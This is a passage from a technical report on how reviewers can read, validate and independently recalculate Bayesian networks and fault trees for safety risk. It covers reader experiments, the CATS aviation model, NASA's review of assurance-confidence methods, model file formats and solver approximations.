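The same diagram can lead to opposite conclusions about why the safeguard failed, depending on whether the network uses noisy-OR or the expert's table. With noisy-OR, evidence of inside help makes an unfamiliar technique less likely, because inside help partly explains the failure. With the expert's table, the same evidence makes an unfamiliar technique much more likely, because the safeguard usually holds against inside help alone.

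Druzdzel and Henrion's template for this kind of reasoning ends with the conclusion that, because one cause explains the effect, "there is no evidence for" the other. That would be wrong in both columns, since even with noisy-OR the probability of an unfamiliar technique is still above its starting value of 10%.

### Experiments with readers

Experiments on how people read risk diagrams mostly compare fault trees, or the attack trees derived from them, with diagrams other than Bayesian networks. In 2017 Harjinder Lallie and colleagues compared fault trees with attack graphs, which show the states a system passes through as an attacker approaches a goal. The attack graphs were more effective, and participants with a computer science background strongly outperformed the others on both diagrams, according to *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability*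 (Schiele and Gadyatskaya, 2025). Lallie, Debattista and Bal (2018) later surveyed 212 people for *Evaluating practitioner cyber-security attack graph configuration preferences* and found a preference for the attack graph's top-down flow over the fault tree's bottom-up order.

These results suggest that a tree is not always the easier diagram to read. They are not evidence that Bayesian networks are easier to read, though, because an attack graph can map routes without probability tables.

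Fault trees have the advantage of standard symbols. In *A Review of Attack Graph and Attack Tree Visual Syntax*, Lallie, Debattista and Bal (2019) examined more than 180 attack graphs and attack trees and found over 70 ways of drawing the graphs alone. Many attack graphs also do not show whether an attacker needs all the conditions leading to a step or only one. The arrows in a Bayesian network have the same ambiguity.

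The closest to a matched comparison is a bachelor's thesis, *From Attack Trees to Attack Graphs* (Gerritse, 2026). Gerritse used software to convert attack-defence trees, which include countermeasures, into attack graphs, so that both diagrams contained the same information. The 36 participants were mainly computer science students, friends, relatives and their colleagues, and 25 had an IT background. Each participant saw both diagrams, in alternating order.

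Of the 36 participants, 29 preferred the tree for identifying the attacker's main goal. This preference reflected taste more than performance, since 35 of 36 answers were correct both for a simple tree and for a simple graph of a different scenario. Participants also had the harder task of listing every valid route in a scenario that combined OR gates, AND gates and steps in a fixed order. Their lists were more complete with the graph, although many still preferred the tree.

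Those routes resemble minimal cut sets. A graph displays them, but readers of a fault tree have to work them out from the gates. The result therefore supports giving reviewers the list of cut sets as well as the tree, and suggests that some of the readability people attribute to fault trees comes from the list.

Preference and performance also differed in *A controlled experiment on component fault trees* (Jung, Jedlitschka and colleagues, 2013), which compared ordinary fault trees with a version divided into parts that match the system's components. Eighteen participants used each method for safety modelling tasks from aviation. They rated the component version significantly higher for consistency, clarity and maintainability, but the number of correct solutions did not differ significantly. *Experimental comparison of two safety analysis methods and its replication* (Jung, Höfig and colleagues,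 2013) reports that the group included eleven industry experts and seven academics working towards doctorates. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in correctness. It is still a reason not to assume that reviewers who call a diagram clear have understood it.

Two larger studies of attack-defence trees found few differences between groups of users or between notations. Schiele and Gadyatskaya gave the same tasks to 53 people with a strong computer science background and 49 with a limited one, and found no significant difference in how well they used the trees or what they thought of them. This conflicts with the 2017 experiment, which found a large effect of background. In *Empirical assessment of the perception of graphical threat model acceptability* (2025), the same researchers asked 38 students to model cyberattacks from news articles using attack-defence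 trees, attack graphs and CORAS, a notation with separate symbols for threats, vulnerabilities and assets. The three did not differ significantly in acceptability, which combined the students' performance with their opinions.

Better graphics may not help much. In *Improving Attack Graph Visual Syntax Configurations*, Sherzhanov, Atlam and colleagues (2024) tested 83 people, 37 of them experts, on an attack graph with brighter colours, denser lines and more varied shapes than an earlier design. The changes did not significantly improve non-experts' understanding. Several explanation methods for Bayesian networks use colour or line thickness to show the influence of evidence, and these should be tested before anyone relies on them in a review.

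The best-known trials with Bayesian networks concern people who build them. *BARD*, by Nyberg, Nicholson and colleagues, describes software of the same name that small groups use to build a network together. Its developers made it for intelligence analysts and included online training and a simple tool that drafts a written explanation of the finished network. In an experiment with individuals, people who built a network with BARD scored on average 0.8 standard deviations higher in probabilistic reasoning than the comparison group (Glass's Δ = 0.8), a large effect. If scores follow a normal curve, the average BARD user did better than about 79% of the comparison group.

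That is good evidence that ordinary people can learn to reason with networks. It is weaker evidence about audits, because someone who has built a network already knows what its variables mean and why each arrow is there, while a reviewer has to work these out from somebody else's model. *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?* (2021) describes a survey closer to the reviewer's task, which asked people to interpret explanations produced by four methods. But it compares those methods with each other, not with a fault tree.

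None of these experiments tested whether professional reviewers can find planted errors in a fault tree and a Bayesian network of the same system, so the claim that reviewers miss more errors in networks is plausible but untested. A trial would need several kinds of error, including a wrong number, a missing common cause and a wrong combination of causes, because each notation may make different errors easier to find. It should also give the group reviewing each notation the usual aids, such as cut sets for the tree and weights of evidence for the network.

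### Fluent explanations that do not match the calculation

Lacave and Díez regard explanation as a way to convince users that a system's results are correct. They cite an experiment with MYCIN, an early medical expert system, in which doctors were very reluctant to accept advice if they did not understand how the program had obtained it. This is also a danger for an auditor, because an explanation may make people more willing to accept a result even when the result is wrong.

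Language models increase the danger because they can write a convincing explanation from the variable names alone. Given two failed safeguards and a variable called "unseen technique", a language model might write that two independent failures would be an unlikely coincidence, so the attacker probably used a new technique. This explanation would sound reasonable for every version of the network below.

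| Version of the model | Probability of C after both failures |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.93 |
| C starts at 0.01 instead of 0.1 | 0.55 |
| The second safeguard always fails when the first does | 0.55 |
| C raises each failure probability only to 0.10 | 0.31 |

In the last version, "probably" is wrong. In the third, the failures are not independent and the second is no evidence at all.

A reviewer can test whether an explanation describes the network's calculation by making several altered copies of the model, calculating the results with ordinary network software, and asking for a new explanation of each copy without mentioning what has changed. If an explanation still gives the same reasons when the calculation no longer supports them, it does not describe the calculation. The reviewer should include copies in which the correct answer is surprising, such as one that uses the expert's table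 for inside help, because a language model that relies on familiar patterns is most likely to make mistakes there.

Simpler checks can catch many other mistakes. Software can recalculate every number in the text. If the text calls a finding important, the reviewer can remove that finding and see how much the result changes. For example, without the second failure, the probability of C falls from 0.93 to 0.55. The reviewer should also list the findings with the largest weights and check that the text mentions them, particularly any that count against the conclusion, because an explanation can be accurate in every sentence and still omit the strongest contrary evidence.

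Templates need the same checks. They are less likely than a language model to invent a reason, but a template could have produced the false sentence about colds and allergies. Language models have the advantage that they can answer follow-up questions and put results into the operational terms that users of the Dutch aviation model asked for. An analyst can keep that advantage by having network software do all the calculations and giving the language model only the results to describe.

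A follow-up question can also test whether a reviewer understood an explanation or was merely persuaded by it. After reading about the two failures, the reviewer could estimate the probability of C if the second safeguard had held, which is 0.37 according to the network. A reviewer who answers that C would still be very likely has accepted the conclusion without understanding how much it depended on the second failure.

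## Validating a network when outcome data are scarce

A reviewer can understand exactly how a network reached its conclusion and still not know whether the conclusion is true. The obvious test is to compare the predicted number of accidents with the actual number, but for rare accidents this can take too many trials to be practical.

### Three million trials without an accident

Suppose a model puts the probability of an accident below one in a million per trial, where a trial might be a flight or an attempted attack. If the true probability is p, the chance of no accidents in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support the model's claim with 95% confidence, a tester needs so many accident-free trials that the result would have only a 5% chance if p were one in a million:

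(1 − 0.000001)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3,000,000.

If one accident happens during the trials, the number of trials needed rises to about 4.7 million. The trials must also resemble future use, which is doubtful if attackers keep changing their methods.

Airlines make enough flights for a test of this size. The Netherlands Ministry of Transport report gives a preliminary estimate of 5.6 fatal accidents per ten million flights from CATS, the Dutch aviation network. The FAA's data for 1995 to 2013 cover 208.6 million flights, which would include about 117 fatal accidents at that rate. An error of a factor of two in the total would be obvious. But a type of accident that contributes 1% of the total would happen about once, with a 31% chance of not happening at all. Choosing between safety measures requires the figures for individual types of accident, which are the hardest to test.

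### Seven kinds of validity

When outcomes are too rare to validate a network, a reviewer needs other evidence. *A proposed validation framework for expert elicited Bayesian Networks* (Pitchforth and Mengersen, 2013) adapts seven kinds of validity from psychometrics, where researchers try to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence. Their network modelled how long arriving passengers take to pass through Australian airports.

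They begin with nomological validity, meaning whether the model fits into existing research. Checking this also helps identify other models for comparison. For five other kinds of validity, they ask separate questions about the network's structure, the states of its variables and its numbers.

| Validity | Structure | States | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the variables and arrows look as experts expect? | Do the states reflect what experts know? | Are the probabilities close to what experts expect? |
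| Content | Does the model contain all the relevant factors and links, and no others? | Does each variable have all its possible states, and no irrelevant ones? | Do the tables cover every known possibility? |
| Concurrent | Does part of the network behave like the matching part of a related network? | Do both divide the shared variables in the same way? | Do the probabilities match? |
| Convergent | How similar is the network to models of similar systems? | Do they divide similar variables in similar ways? | Are the probabilities similar? |
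| Discriminant | How different is the network from models of different systems? | Do they divide their variables differently? | Do variables with opposite meanings have different probabilities? |

The last check is for predictive validity, meaning that the network behaves like the real system, including under extreme conditions. For instance, if no passengers arrive, the airport network should assign a probability of 1 to no passengers being processed.

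Some of these questions catch simple mistakes, such as a variable with the states "above twelve people" and "below twelve people", which fails on content because it has no state for exactly twelve. Pitchforth and Mengersen consider face validity the weakest kind, because experts rarely disagree with their own judgements, and recommend that one group of experts builds the network and another checks it. For discriminant validity, they suggest showing experts several plausible versions and asking them to pick the right one. A reviewer could show them versions with and without an arrow between the two safeguards.

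Most of the framework compares a network with opinions, publications or other models, which may all share the same mistake. If every specialist believed that the two safeguards failed independently, a model giving 0.01 could do well on all five kinds in the table. Pitchforth and Mengersen accept that a reviewer often cannot say whether a network has passed a test and must weigh the results together. They had not yet applied the full framework to their airport network.

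### What the CATS team checked

The CATS consortium was most thorough about verification, checking that a model works as specified. The risk consultancy DNV first built the fault trees in a spreadsheet that showed the result at every gate, and manual checks of these results found errors. DNV also calculated each tree downwards, to divide the top event's probability among its causes, and upwards, to recombine them, and the probabilities were identical. The team then rebuilt the trees as Bayesian networks to confirm that the calculations matched the gates.

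These checks can find a wrong formula or a missing branch, but not a wrong input. If the probability at the top were twice its true value, the downward calculation would double the probabilities of the causes, and the upward calculation would return the same wrong figure.

Calibration, or adjusting the model until its output matches known answers, had left no data for independent validation. The consortium had also postponed case studies and comparisons with other models, so only limited checks remained.

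| Check | What the consortium did |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Discussed several example calculations with the project's advisory groups and found "no real anomalies" |
| Sensitivity analysis | Built a tool and found no effects that a closer look at reality could not explain |
| Scientific peer review | Listed seven papers by members of the team |

The advisory groups already knew the project, so they were not the separate group of checkers that Pitchforth and Mengersen recommend. The sensitivity check was also weak because people can often explain a surprising result after seeing it. Journal referees can judge a method from its description in a paper, but are unlikely to check a few thousand numbers.

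At least one CATS prediction could be tested against later data. The model gave a relatively low risk of crews flying a working aircraft into the ground, because the consortium assumed that all commercial aircraft had terrain warning systems. The consortium noted that this prediction could not be obtained from accident data. Someone could now compare the 2008 version of the model with accidents since then, which the consortium could not have used for calibration. The same test would work for any network whose developers keep a dated copy, if it predicts events that happen often enough to be counted.

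### Tests that do not need accidents

Variables in the middle of a network often describe common events, so analysts can check them with less data than the final outcome requires. NLR's 2003 network predicted missed approaches on 1.57% of flights, or 1.14% if crews had no training for them. Over 10,000 flights, that is 157 compared with 114, a difference well beyond chance. The same network predicted one collision with the ground in 4 million flights, and it would take about 12 million collision-free flights to support that figure.

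Testing the parts of a model separately does not test how they combine. Suppose an accident requires six safeguards to fail, each with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, the accident has a probability of one in a million. A tester who sees a safeguard hold 29 times in a row can be 95% confident that it fails less than 10% of the time, so testing all six takes 174 trials. Testing the accident probability directly would take about three million. Using the smaller number relies on the failures being independent. If one hidden condition disables all six safeguards together, the accident could be almost as likely as one in ten, and the separate tests could still give the same results.

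Testers can check the independence assumption by creating the conditions under which it should hold. The two-safeguard network assumes that the safeguards fail independently when the attacker uses an unseen technique. If they do, both should fail in about 30 of 100 test attacks with such techniques. If the second always fails when the first does, both will fail in about 55. Where records already exist, *A Graphical Approach to Diagnosing the Validity of the Conditional Independence Assumptions* describes a way to compare a network's missing arrows with the data.

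Precursors, or near misses, also contain information about dependence. Here a precursor is an attack that defeats exactly one safeguard.

| Expected in 1,000 attacks | Safeguards treated as independent | Network with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| One safeguard fails | 180 | 135 |
| Both fail | 10 | 32.5 |

Each safeguard fails 100 times in both columns. In the second column, more of the failures happen in the same attacks, so there are fewer near misses and more harm. A low number of near misses can therefore be a bad sign. This test works only if people record near misses consistently, including those that had no consequences.

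Other tests need no new data. In an extreme-condition test, a reviewer can set one safeguard's probability of failure to zero and confirm that the probability of harm also falls to zero. In a direction-of-effect test, experts who did not build the network write down whether a result should rise or fall before they see it. This might have exposed the odd result in the 1997 nuclear network, where the probability of an "awful" specification fell when the manufacturer's checks looked unsatisfactory. Such tests are better at finding effects in the wrong direction than effects of the wrong size. The noisy-OR table that gave 0.15 instead of 0.90 would pass, because each extra adverse condition still made failure more likely.

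Scoring experts on questions with known answers, as Cooke's protocol does, tests the people who supply the network's probabilities but not the choice of variables and arrows.

### Counterexamples from a NASA review

Validation is even harder for networks that calculate confidence in a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. Analysts can count accidents, but they have no direct record of how much confidence an argument deserved.

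Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed 12 such techniques. Five used Bayesian networks, and none of those five had been tested experimentally. Most proposals relied on a worked example with a plausible answer, so Graydon and Holloway altered the examples to see whether the answers stayed plausible. They found counterexamples for nine techniques, including three of the five that used networks. The other two network techniques had no suitable worked example to alter.

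Denney, Pai and Habli built a network for a system that depends on a pitot probe, which measures airspeed. The network calculated overall confidence as a weighted average of confidence in the probe, the software calculation and the safety argument. Graydon and Holloway considered a hypothetical case in which the probe was observed to fail more often than allowed. The most likely level of overall confidence fell only from "high" to "medium", because good evidence about the software offset the bad evidence about the probe.

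The counterexample for a network from the SERENE project used two imaginary systems, each with four ways to fail. Both had the same four frequencies and the same four severities, but paired differently. The most severe failure had a frequency of 10⁻⁹ in the good system and 10⁻³ in the bad one. Multiplying each frequency by its severity and adding the results gives a total risk of about 1 for the good system and a million for the bad one. (The review prints 10 for the good system, which does not affect the argument.) This network was also missing an arrow. It had no link between a failure's frequency and its severity, so it gave both systems the same safety result.

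The last case, by Zhao and colleagues, included the analyst's confidence that the list of hazards was complete.

| Confidence that the list is complete | Calculated confidence that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 85% (original example) | 89.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% |

Someone almost certain that the list was incomplete would still be 86% confident in the system's safety. A reviewer could have found the reason in one of the probability tables, which gives at least an 80% chance that the argument's premises are adequate even when the list is incomplete. Zhao and colleagues had themselves called that table "very arbitrary".

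Graydon and Holloway conclude that these methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system, though they do not claim that probability theory is at fault. They suggest testing whether different people get similar results for the same argument, and whether systems with lower calculated confidence have more accidents.

Replying in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) agree that the result for the incomplete hazard list is implausible, and blame the use of a generic network. They think each network must be designed around the dependencies in the particular argument. In their software testing example, an error in the specification can affect both the software and the test oracle, the means of deciding whether the software gave the right answer. With their illustrative numbers, incorrect software passes the tests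 33% of the time. Requiring high confidence that the specification is testable reduces this to 13%.

They also check an argument's logic before calculating anything, so they would never do the calculation for an argument whose hazard list is almost certainly incomplete. For the original example, their method multiplies the 90% confidence in the other claims by the 85% confidence in the hazard list, which gives 76.5%.

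This answers the extreme cases well, but it relies heavily on the logical check. Bloomfield and Rushby still use averages for some arguments, and accept that one weak claim among many then has little effect on the result. A claim that reviewers consider 60% likely would be harder to screen out than one at 0.1%. Bloomfield and Rushby also set the SERENE network aside as remote from their concerns, and do not test whether different assessors would reach similar figures with their method.

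### Do fault trees do better?

Analysts also have few accidents against which to test fault trees. In their review of WASH-1400, Lewis and colleagues wrote that fault trees and event trees cannot, in principle, be complete. An analyst can at most show with reasonable assurance that the omitted causes contribute little. The reviewers considered peer review the best way to establish a study's credibility, though they did not settle how accurate the core-melt figure was.

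Fault trees are easier to test when their basic events are failures of parts with long service records, such as pumps and valves. But a Bayesian network of the same parts could use the same records.

Nuclear analysts have also compared the work of separate teams. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) reviews four exercises that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre organised around realistic problems in system reliability, common cause failures, human reliability and accident sequences. In the *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*, ten teams analysed the same set of problems for the auxiliary feedwater system of the Grohnde reactor in Germany. *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* (Poucet, 1988) reports that fifteen teams from eleven countries took part in the human reliability exercise.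 The accident-sequence exercise used event trees and fault trees, and its ultimate aim, according to the EU research database CORDIS, was to identify the best procedures for analysts.

The Joint Research Centre wanted to measure the uncertainties in such analyses and eventually agree on common procedures. Analysts shared a notation but evidently still modeled common causes and human error differently. With the two safeguards, for example, one team might overlook the shared cause and get 0.01, while another includes it and gets 0.0325.

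Disagreement between teams is more informative than agreement. If two estimates differ by a factor of 3.25, at least one must be wrong by a factor of 1.8 or more, even if the true value is unknown. Teams that agree may still both be wrong, especially if they had the same training and used the same data.

A benchmark exercise could also compare the two methods directly. The organisers would give every team the same documents and assign half the teams to fault trees and half to Bayesian networks. If estimates varied as much within each group as between the groups, the choice of analyst would matter more than the choice of method. To test accuracy as well as agreement, the organisers could withhold records of near misses and ask every team to predict them.

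## Model files, software dependence and independent recalculation

In a recalculation, a second team solves a model that another team built. This is a narrower test than a benchmark exercise, where each team builds its own model. If the recalculation gives a different answer, the cause is the file, the software, its settings or a mistake by one of the teams.

### What the second team needs

For a small network like the two-safeguard example, the diagram and tables are enough. For a larger model, the second team also needs the exact definition of each state, the observations behind each result, and the algorithm and its settings. Publications often omit such details. *A Comprehensive Scoping Review of Bayesian Networks in Healthcare* (2020) criticizes papers that state only that a network's structure came from experts or the literature. For probabilities taken from the literature, it recommends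 listing the publications, the reasons for choosing them and the degree of trust in each number.

Discretisation, which divides a continuous quantity into bands, can change a result without leaving a sign in the finished table. Suppose an attacker's skill is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and each safeguard fails with a probability equal to skill to the ninth power. Each safeguard then fails 10% of the time, and if skill is the only link between them, both fail 5.3% of the time. A modeller who splits skill into two equal bands and uses the average failure probability in each gets 2.0% for both failing. Ten bands give 4.9%. Each safeguard fails 10% of the time in every version, so only someone who knows the original curve can find the error.

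A file should also keep the data behind its numbers. *Opportunities and Challenges in Integrating System Safety Models into SysML* (Sherry, Shortle and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a flight controller that fails once in 1,000 hours of testing, a rate of 0.001 per hour. Ten failures in 10,000 hours would give the same rate, but the standard deviation under the paper's method would be about 0.0003 instead of 0.0012. A file that contains only "0.001" doesn't show this difference in uncertainty.

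If the software uses random sampling, the second team needs the random seed, the number from which the program generates its samples. The same program run with the same seed should give an identical answer, even if that answer is inaccurate. Running it with different seeds shows how much the answer varies. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026), for example, loaded six well-known networks from public files and sampled each with 50 seeds.

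### Fault-tree files

Large nuclear fault tree models can be hard to move between programs, even though their gates are standard, because they also contain instructions that may work in only one program. Some of these instructions delete physically impossible combinations of failures, and others change a scenario's probability to allow for operators recovering from a fault. According to the Open-PSA Initiative, which promotes a common file format, the model's basic events, gates and trees are of little help in understanding such features. This seriously limits the claim that a reviewer can simply read a tree.

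The initiative's format has separate layers for probabilities, gates, special rules, event trees and results. The rules layer includes groups of basic events with common causes. The results layer has fields for the model version, the calculation program and the cutoffs. *Anatomy of the Model Exchange Format* explains that an analyst can also attach a written warning to a gate, for instance that it ignores some motor failures, or give each component a room number. A reviewer could use these numbers to find components that a single fire might disable.

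Few programs have fully adopted the format. The current version is 2.0, and the initiative last updated *The Open-PSA Model Exchange Format* in October 2017. Ansys' *Exchange with 3rd Party FTA Tools*, a manual for a commercial program, still describes export to the format as "experimental", and users have to switch it on. In *Enhancement Assessment Framework for Probabilistic Risk Assessment Tools*, Aras and Diaconeasa (2025) gave model exchange the worst of four ratings and considered it not yet feasible between different tools, although a converter from the NRC's program, SAPHIRE, to the Open-PSA format had appeared that summer.

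Regulators have the same problem. In *A Study on Model Exchange Between RiskSpectrum and SAPHIRE PSA codes*, a 2026 conference contribution from South Africa's nuclear regulator, Thabethe and Nevhorwa report that most tools still use proprietary formats. They are developing a way to convert complete models from RiskSpectrum, one of the most widely used nuclear programs, to SAPHIRE.

Conversion can also change a model. When Ansys' program imports one kind of fault-tree file, it assigns the value 1 to any probability written as an equation and displays a warning. If this happened to the two events in which the new technique works against a safeguard, the calculated probability of harm would rise from 0.0325 to 0.102.

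Two newer projects may help. OpenPRA (2025), an open-source project, included a draft schema for risk models in its December 2025 release. RAAML extends SysML, a language engineers use to describe system designs, with a standard way to put fault trees in the same file as the design. Sherry and colleagues linked a fault tree to a design diagram so that a change to either also changes the other, which helps keep safety analysts from working on an old design. But in their example, they assume that the main and backup flight controllers fail independently, and they list common causes among the problems still to solve.

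### Network files

XMLBIF is a common format for exchanging Bayesian networks, and its current version dates from the late 1990s. The commercial programs GeNIe and Hugin have their own formats, which can represent more than XMLBIF can.

| Feature | Open-PSA | XMLBIF | Hugin | GeNIe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND and OR gates | Yes | As tables of zeros and ones | As tables or formulas | As tables or formulas |
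| Full conditional probability tables | Only by adding events | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Continuous variables | Only for quantities such as failure rates | No | Normal distributions | Yes, through equations |
| The inputs to a noisy-OR formula | As gates and extra events | No, only the finished table | Yes | Yes |
| Decisions and their costs | No | Labels exist, but programs may ignore them | Yes | Yes |

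Converting a model file to another format can preserve every probability and still lose information a reviewer needs. If an analyst exports a five-parent noisy-OR table from GeNIe to XMLBIF, the six inputs become 32 separate numbers, and the 0.15 that the formula produced for the safeguard would look like an expert's estimate. If the network includes the decision whether to buy an extra safeguard, a program that reads only the probabilities can reproduce the 0.0325 but cannot check whether the purchase is worthwhile.

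### How programs solve fault trees

Most programs for large fault trees list the minimal cut sets, drop those below a cutoff and add up the rest. For the second two-safeguard tree, the sum of all four cut sets is 9% above the exact answer of 0.0325. A cutoff of 0.003 leaves only the largest cut set, 0.0277, which is 15% too low. A cutoff of 0.0026 gives 0.0330, which is closer than the full sum, but only because dropping cut sets partly offsets the overestimate from adding them.

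For a long time, analysts could not measure these errors in large models because they had no exact answers to compare with. Binary decision diagrams, which arrived in the early 1990s, give exact answers. They branch on one basic event at a time and merge branches that continue in the same way, but at first they needed too much memory for models of more than moderate size. Epstein and Rauzy (2010), in *Can We Trust PSA?*, used this method to solve all 181 accident sequences of a large nuclear model, which allowed one of the first such comparisons. They found that the usual method gave wrong results in a significant proportion of cases and, to a lesser extent, misranked the importance of components. They cautioned against drawing firm conclusions from one model.

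In one of their smaller examples, a system fails if any three of its six components fail, and each component fails with probability 0.1. There are 20 minimal cut sets, each with probability 0.001, so the sum is 0.02, while the exact answer is 0.01585. Summing at least overstates the risk, whereas dropping cut sets understates it, with no guarantee that the loss is small. If the program keeps 1,000 cut sets with probability 10⁻⁹ each and drops a million with probability 10⁻¹¹ each, the reported total is 10⁻⁶ and the true total is 11 times as high.

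Minimal cut sets cause another error because they list only failures. *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA* gives the example of an accident that happens if A and B both fail, or if A works and C fails. If each fails with probability 0.1, the accident has a probability of 0.1. The cut sets omit the condition that A works, which raises the calculated probability to 0.109 even with no other approximation.

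Current programs combine decision diagrams with approximation. *Minimal Cut Set List Quantification with Mutually Exclusive Events and High Probabilities* (Bäckström, Krcal and Wang, 2026) explains how RiskSpectrum uses a decision diagram for the most important cut sets and an approximation for the rest. If the diagram grows too large, the program approximates more of the cut sets. The size limit can be set by the user or by the computer's memory, so a team independently recalculating the result needs to know it.

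Bäckström and colleagues also describe a problem with strong earthquakes, which make many failures likely at once. If both parts of the list include events that cannot happen together, the program adds the two results. If the results were 0.6 and 0.3, for example, the program would give 0.9, while its usual formula would give 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72. They propose a correction. The problem is relevant to AI because a safeguard's probability of failing against a new attack may also be high.

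Exact calculation is not always possible. Yan and Andrews note that a poor ordering of the events can make it impossible to build the decision diagram. *Notes on Computational Uncertainties in Probabilistic Risk/Safety Assessment* (2018) explains that the underlying problem is "#P-hard", which means nobody knows a method that stays fast for every large model. It describes the usual approximations as very good when probabilities are low and the model is not too large.

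The same paper suggests that fault trees may also dominate because richer models take longer to calculate, so engineers seldom use them. It adds that safety standards recommend trees and similar diagrams, and that persuading a regulator to accept an alternative takes a very long time. The paper does not document particular cases, but if it is right, fault trees are accepted partly because they are quicker to calculate, not only because they are easy to read.

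### How programs solve Bayesian networks

The usual exact method for a Bayesian network is the junction tree. The program groups the variables into overlapping clusters, calculates a table for each, and passes the results between them. The two-safeguard network has one cluster containing C and both safeguards, and a second containing both safeguards and the harm. In the first, the program adds the probability that both safeguards fail with C, 0.03025, to the probability that both fail without it, 0.00225. It then passes the total, 0.0325, to the second cluster as the probability of harm.

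This gives the exact answer, apart from rounding, if the clusters are small. A cluster of 30 yes/no variables has a table of about a billion entries, and each further variable doubles it. In a densely connected network, the program may have to sample instead, drawing a state for each variable in turn many times and counting how often the harm occurs.

With n independent samples and a true probability p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the two safeguards, where p is 0.0325, the results would vary as follows.

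| Samples | Standard error | Range containing about 95% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0056 | 0.0215 to 0.0435 |
| 10,000 | 0.0018 | 0.0290 to 0.0360 |
| 100,000 | 0.0006 | 0.0314 to 0.0336 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0322 to 0.0328 |

Estimating the probability of a rarer accident takes far more samples. If the probability is one in a million, a million samples have a 37% chance of containing no accident, and a standard error of 10% takes about 100 million samples. Observations increase the number needed further if the program discards samples that do not match them. To estimate how often C was present when the harm occurred, the program could use only about 325 of 10,000 samples.

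A program can reduce the error by sampling only the conditions and calculating the probability of an accident under each. If it samples C and calculates the rest, the standard error with 10,000 samples falls from 0.0018 to 0.0009. CATS, the Dutch aviation network, similarly treats the probability of system failure as a quantity that varies with conditions such as training and fatigue.

### The duplicate calculations for CATS

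The CATS team calculated its fault trees three times. In one tree, flight crews handle the aircraft inappropriately on 4.57 of every million take-offs. The risk consultancy DNV first worked from the top down, attributing a third of these cases, or 1.52 per million, to each of weather, training and handling. It then worked from the bottom up, adding the three causes together. The rounded figures add up to 4.56, but the full calculations gave identical results, according to the Netherlands Ministry of Transport report. The team then implemented the trees independently as Bayesian networks to check that the calculations matched the gates.

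DNV also checked that the shares of the causes added up to 1 at each barrier, the point where something should have stopped the accident. A second person reviewed each part of the work, and the depth of the review depended on how competent the analyst had proved in earlier reviews. In some cases DNV and the aerospace laboratory NLR had estimated the same event separately, so the team could compare their figures. The team also kept an inventory of accidents to check that each calculation counted every relevant accident exactly once.

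The tree calculations in the CATS check were a fairly easy test because no basic event appeared twice in a tree, so a program that mishandles repeated events would still have passed. The Ministry's report explains the problem with repeated events. "X and either Y or Z" means the same as "X and Y, or X and Z", but the second version mentions X twice. If each event has a probability of 0.1, multiplying through the gates gives the correct 0.019 for the first version but an incorrect 0.0199 for the second.

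Recalculating the finished network required software that Delft University of Technology and its partners had written or adapted for the project. UNINET did the mathematics, and other programs handled the user's settings, the database, the sensitivity analysis and the graphs. The Ministry's report calls UNINET open source. Outsiders can inspect open-source code, but rerunning the model with the same code would repeat any errors in it.

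The software also changed some inputs. If a user entered a value outside the permitted range, it substituted the nearest permitted value. If two settings conflicted, it gave priority to the one closer to the accident in the network. The output included the adjustments made for consistency, so the second team would need it as well as the original settings. A user could also select "bad weather", which multiplied several probabilities by factors from the database, so somebody with only the network file could not reproduce the result.

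### How many published networks can be rerun

The largest public collection that Leonelli (2024) compares, *bnRep*, contained 214 networks from more than 150 publications, most of them from 2020 onwards, in a form that users can run in the statistical program R. Three other collections had 31, 75 and 46 networks. These figures do not show what share of published networks is available, because Leonelli does not report how many papers had no usable model.

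The collection is still good evidence that small and medium-sized networks can be shared. According to *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025), which reused it, each entry records whether the structure and the probabilities came from data, experts or other sources. This is much less detailed than recording the source of each number. The collection also excludes networks like CATS, which have correlations on their arrows instead of probability tables, although Leonelli planned to add such networks.

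Fault trees have no clear advantage over Bayesian networks for independent recalculation. Aras and Diaconeasa found no public set of benchmark models for nuclear risk software. A regulator may have its own plant models, as the NRC does, but an outside researcher can obtain a Bayesian network to rerun more easily than a full nuclear risk assessment.

### A recalculation procedure

The second team should work from a fixed copy of the model, so that nobody can change it during the test.

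1. Rerun the model with the original software, settings and seed. If the published result does not come back, the file or the settings are incomplete.
2. Import the model into a program with a separately written calculation engine. Before calculating anything, compare the number of variables, states, arrows or gates, and then every probability.
3. Recalculate several intermediate results as well as the final one. Include a case with observations and an extreme case, such as one safeguard that never fails.
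4. Use an exact method if possible. Otherwise repeat the sampling with new seeds, or lower the fault tree's cutoff tenfold until the total stops changing.
5. Explain every difference above the tolerance before correcting either version.

No single tolerance suits every comparison. The following are reasonable starting points.

| Comparison | Tolerance | For the two safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Same software, file, settings and seed | Every published digit | 0.0325 |
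| Two exact methods | One part in a million | 0.0325 from both the network and the tree |
| Sampling and an exact method | Three standard errors | 0.0308 to 0.0342 with 100,000 samples |
| Two sampling runs with different seeds | Three standard errors of the difference | A gap of up to 0.0024 with 100,000 samples each |
| A fault tree before and after a tenfold lower cutoff | 1% of the total | A drop from 0.003 to 0.0003 fails, since the total rises by 28% |
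| The sum of the cut sets and an exact method | Small enough not to change the decision | 9% too high |

The last tolerance depends on what the result is for. In the earlier example, the developer should buy an extra safeguard if the probability of harm is above 0.04. The exact answer and the sum of the cut sets are both below that, so the 9% error doesn't change the decision. If a cheaper safeguard lowered the threshold to 0.034, the developer would buy it based on the sum but not based on the exact answer.

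## Tracing the numbers in a frontier AI risk network

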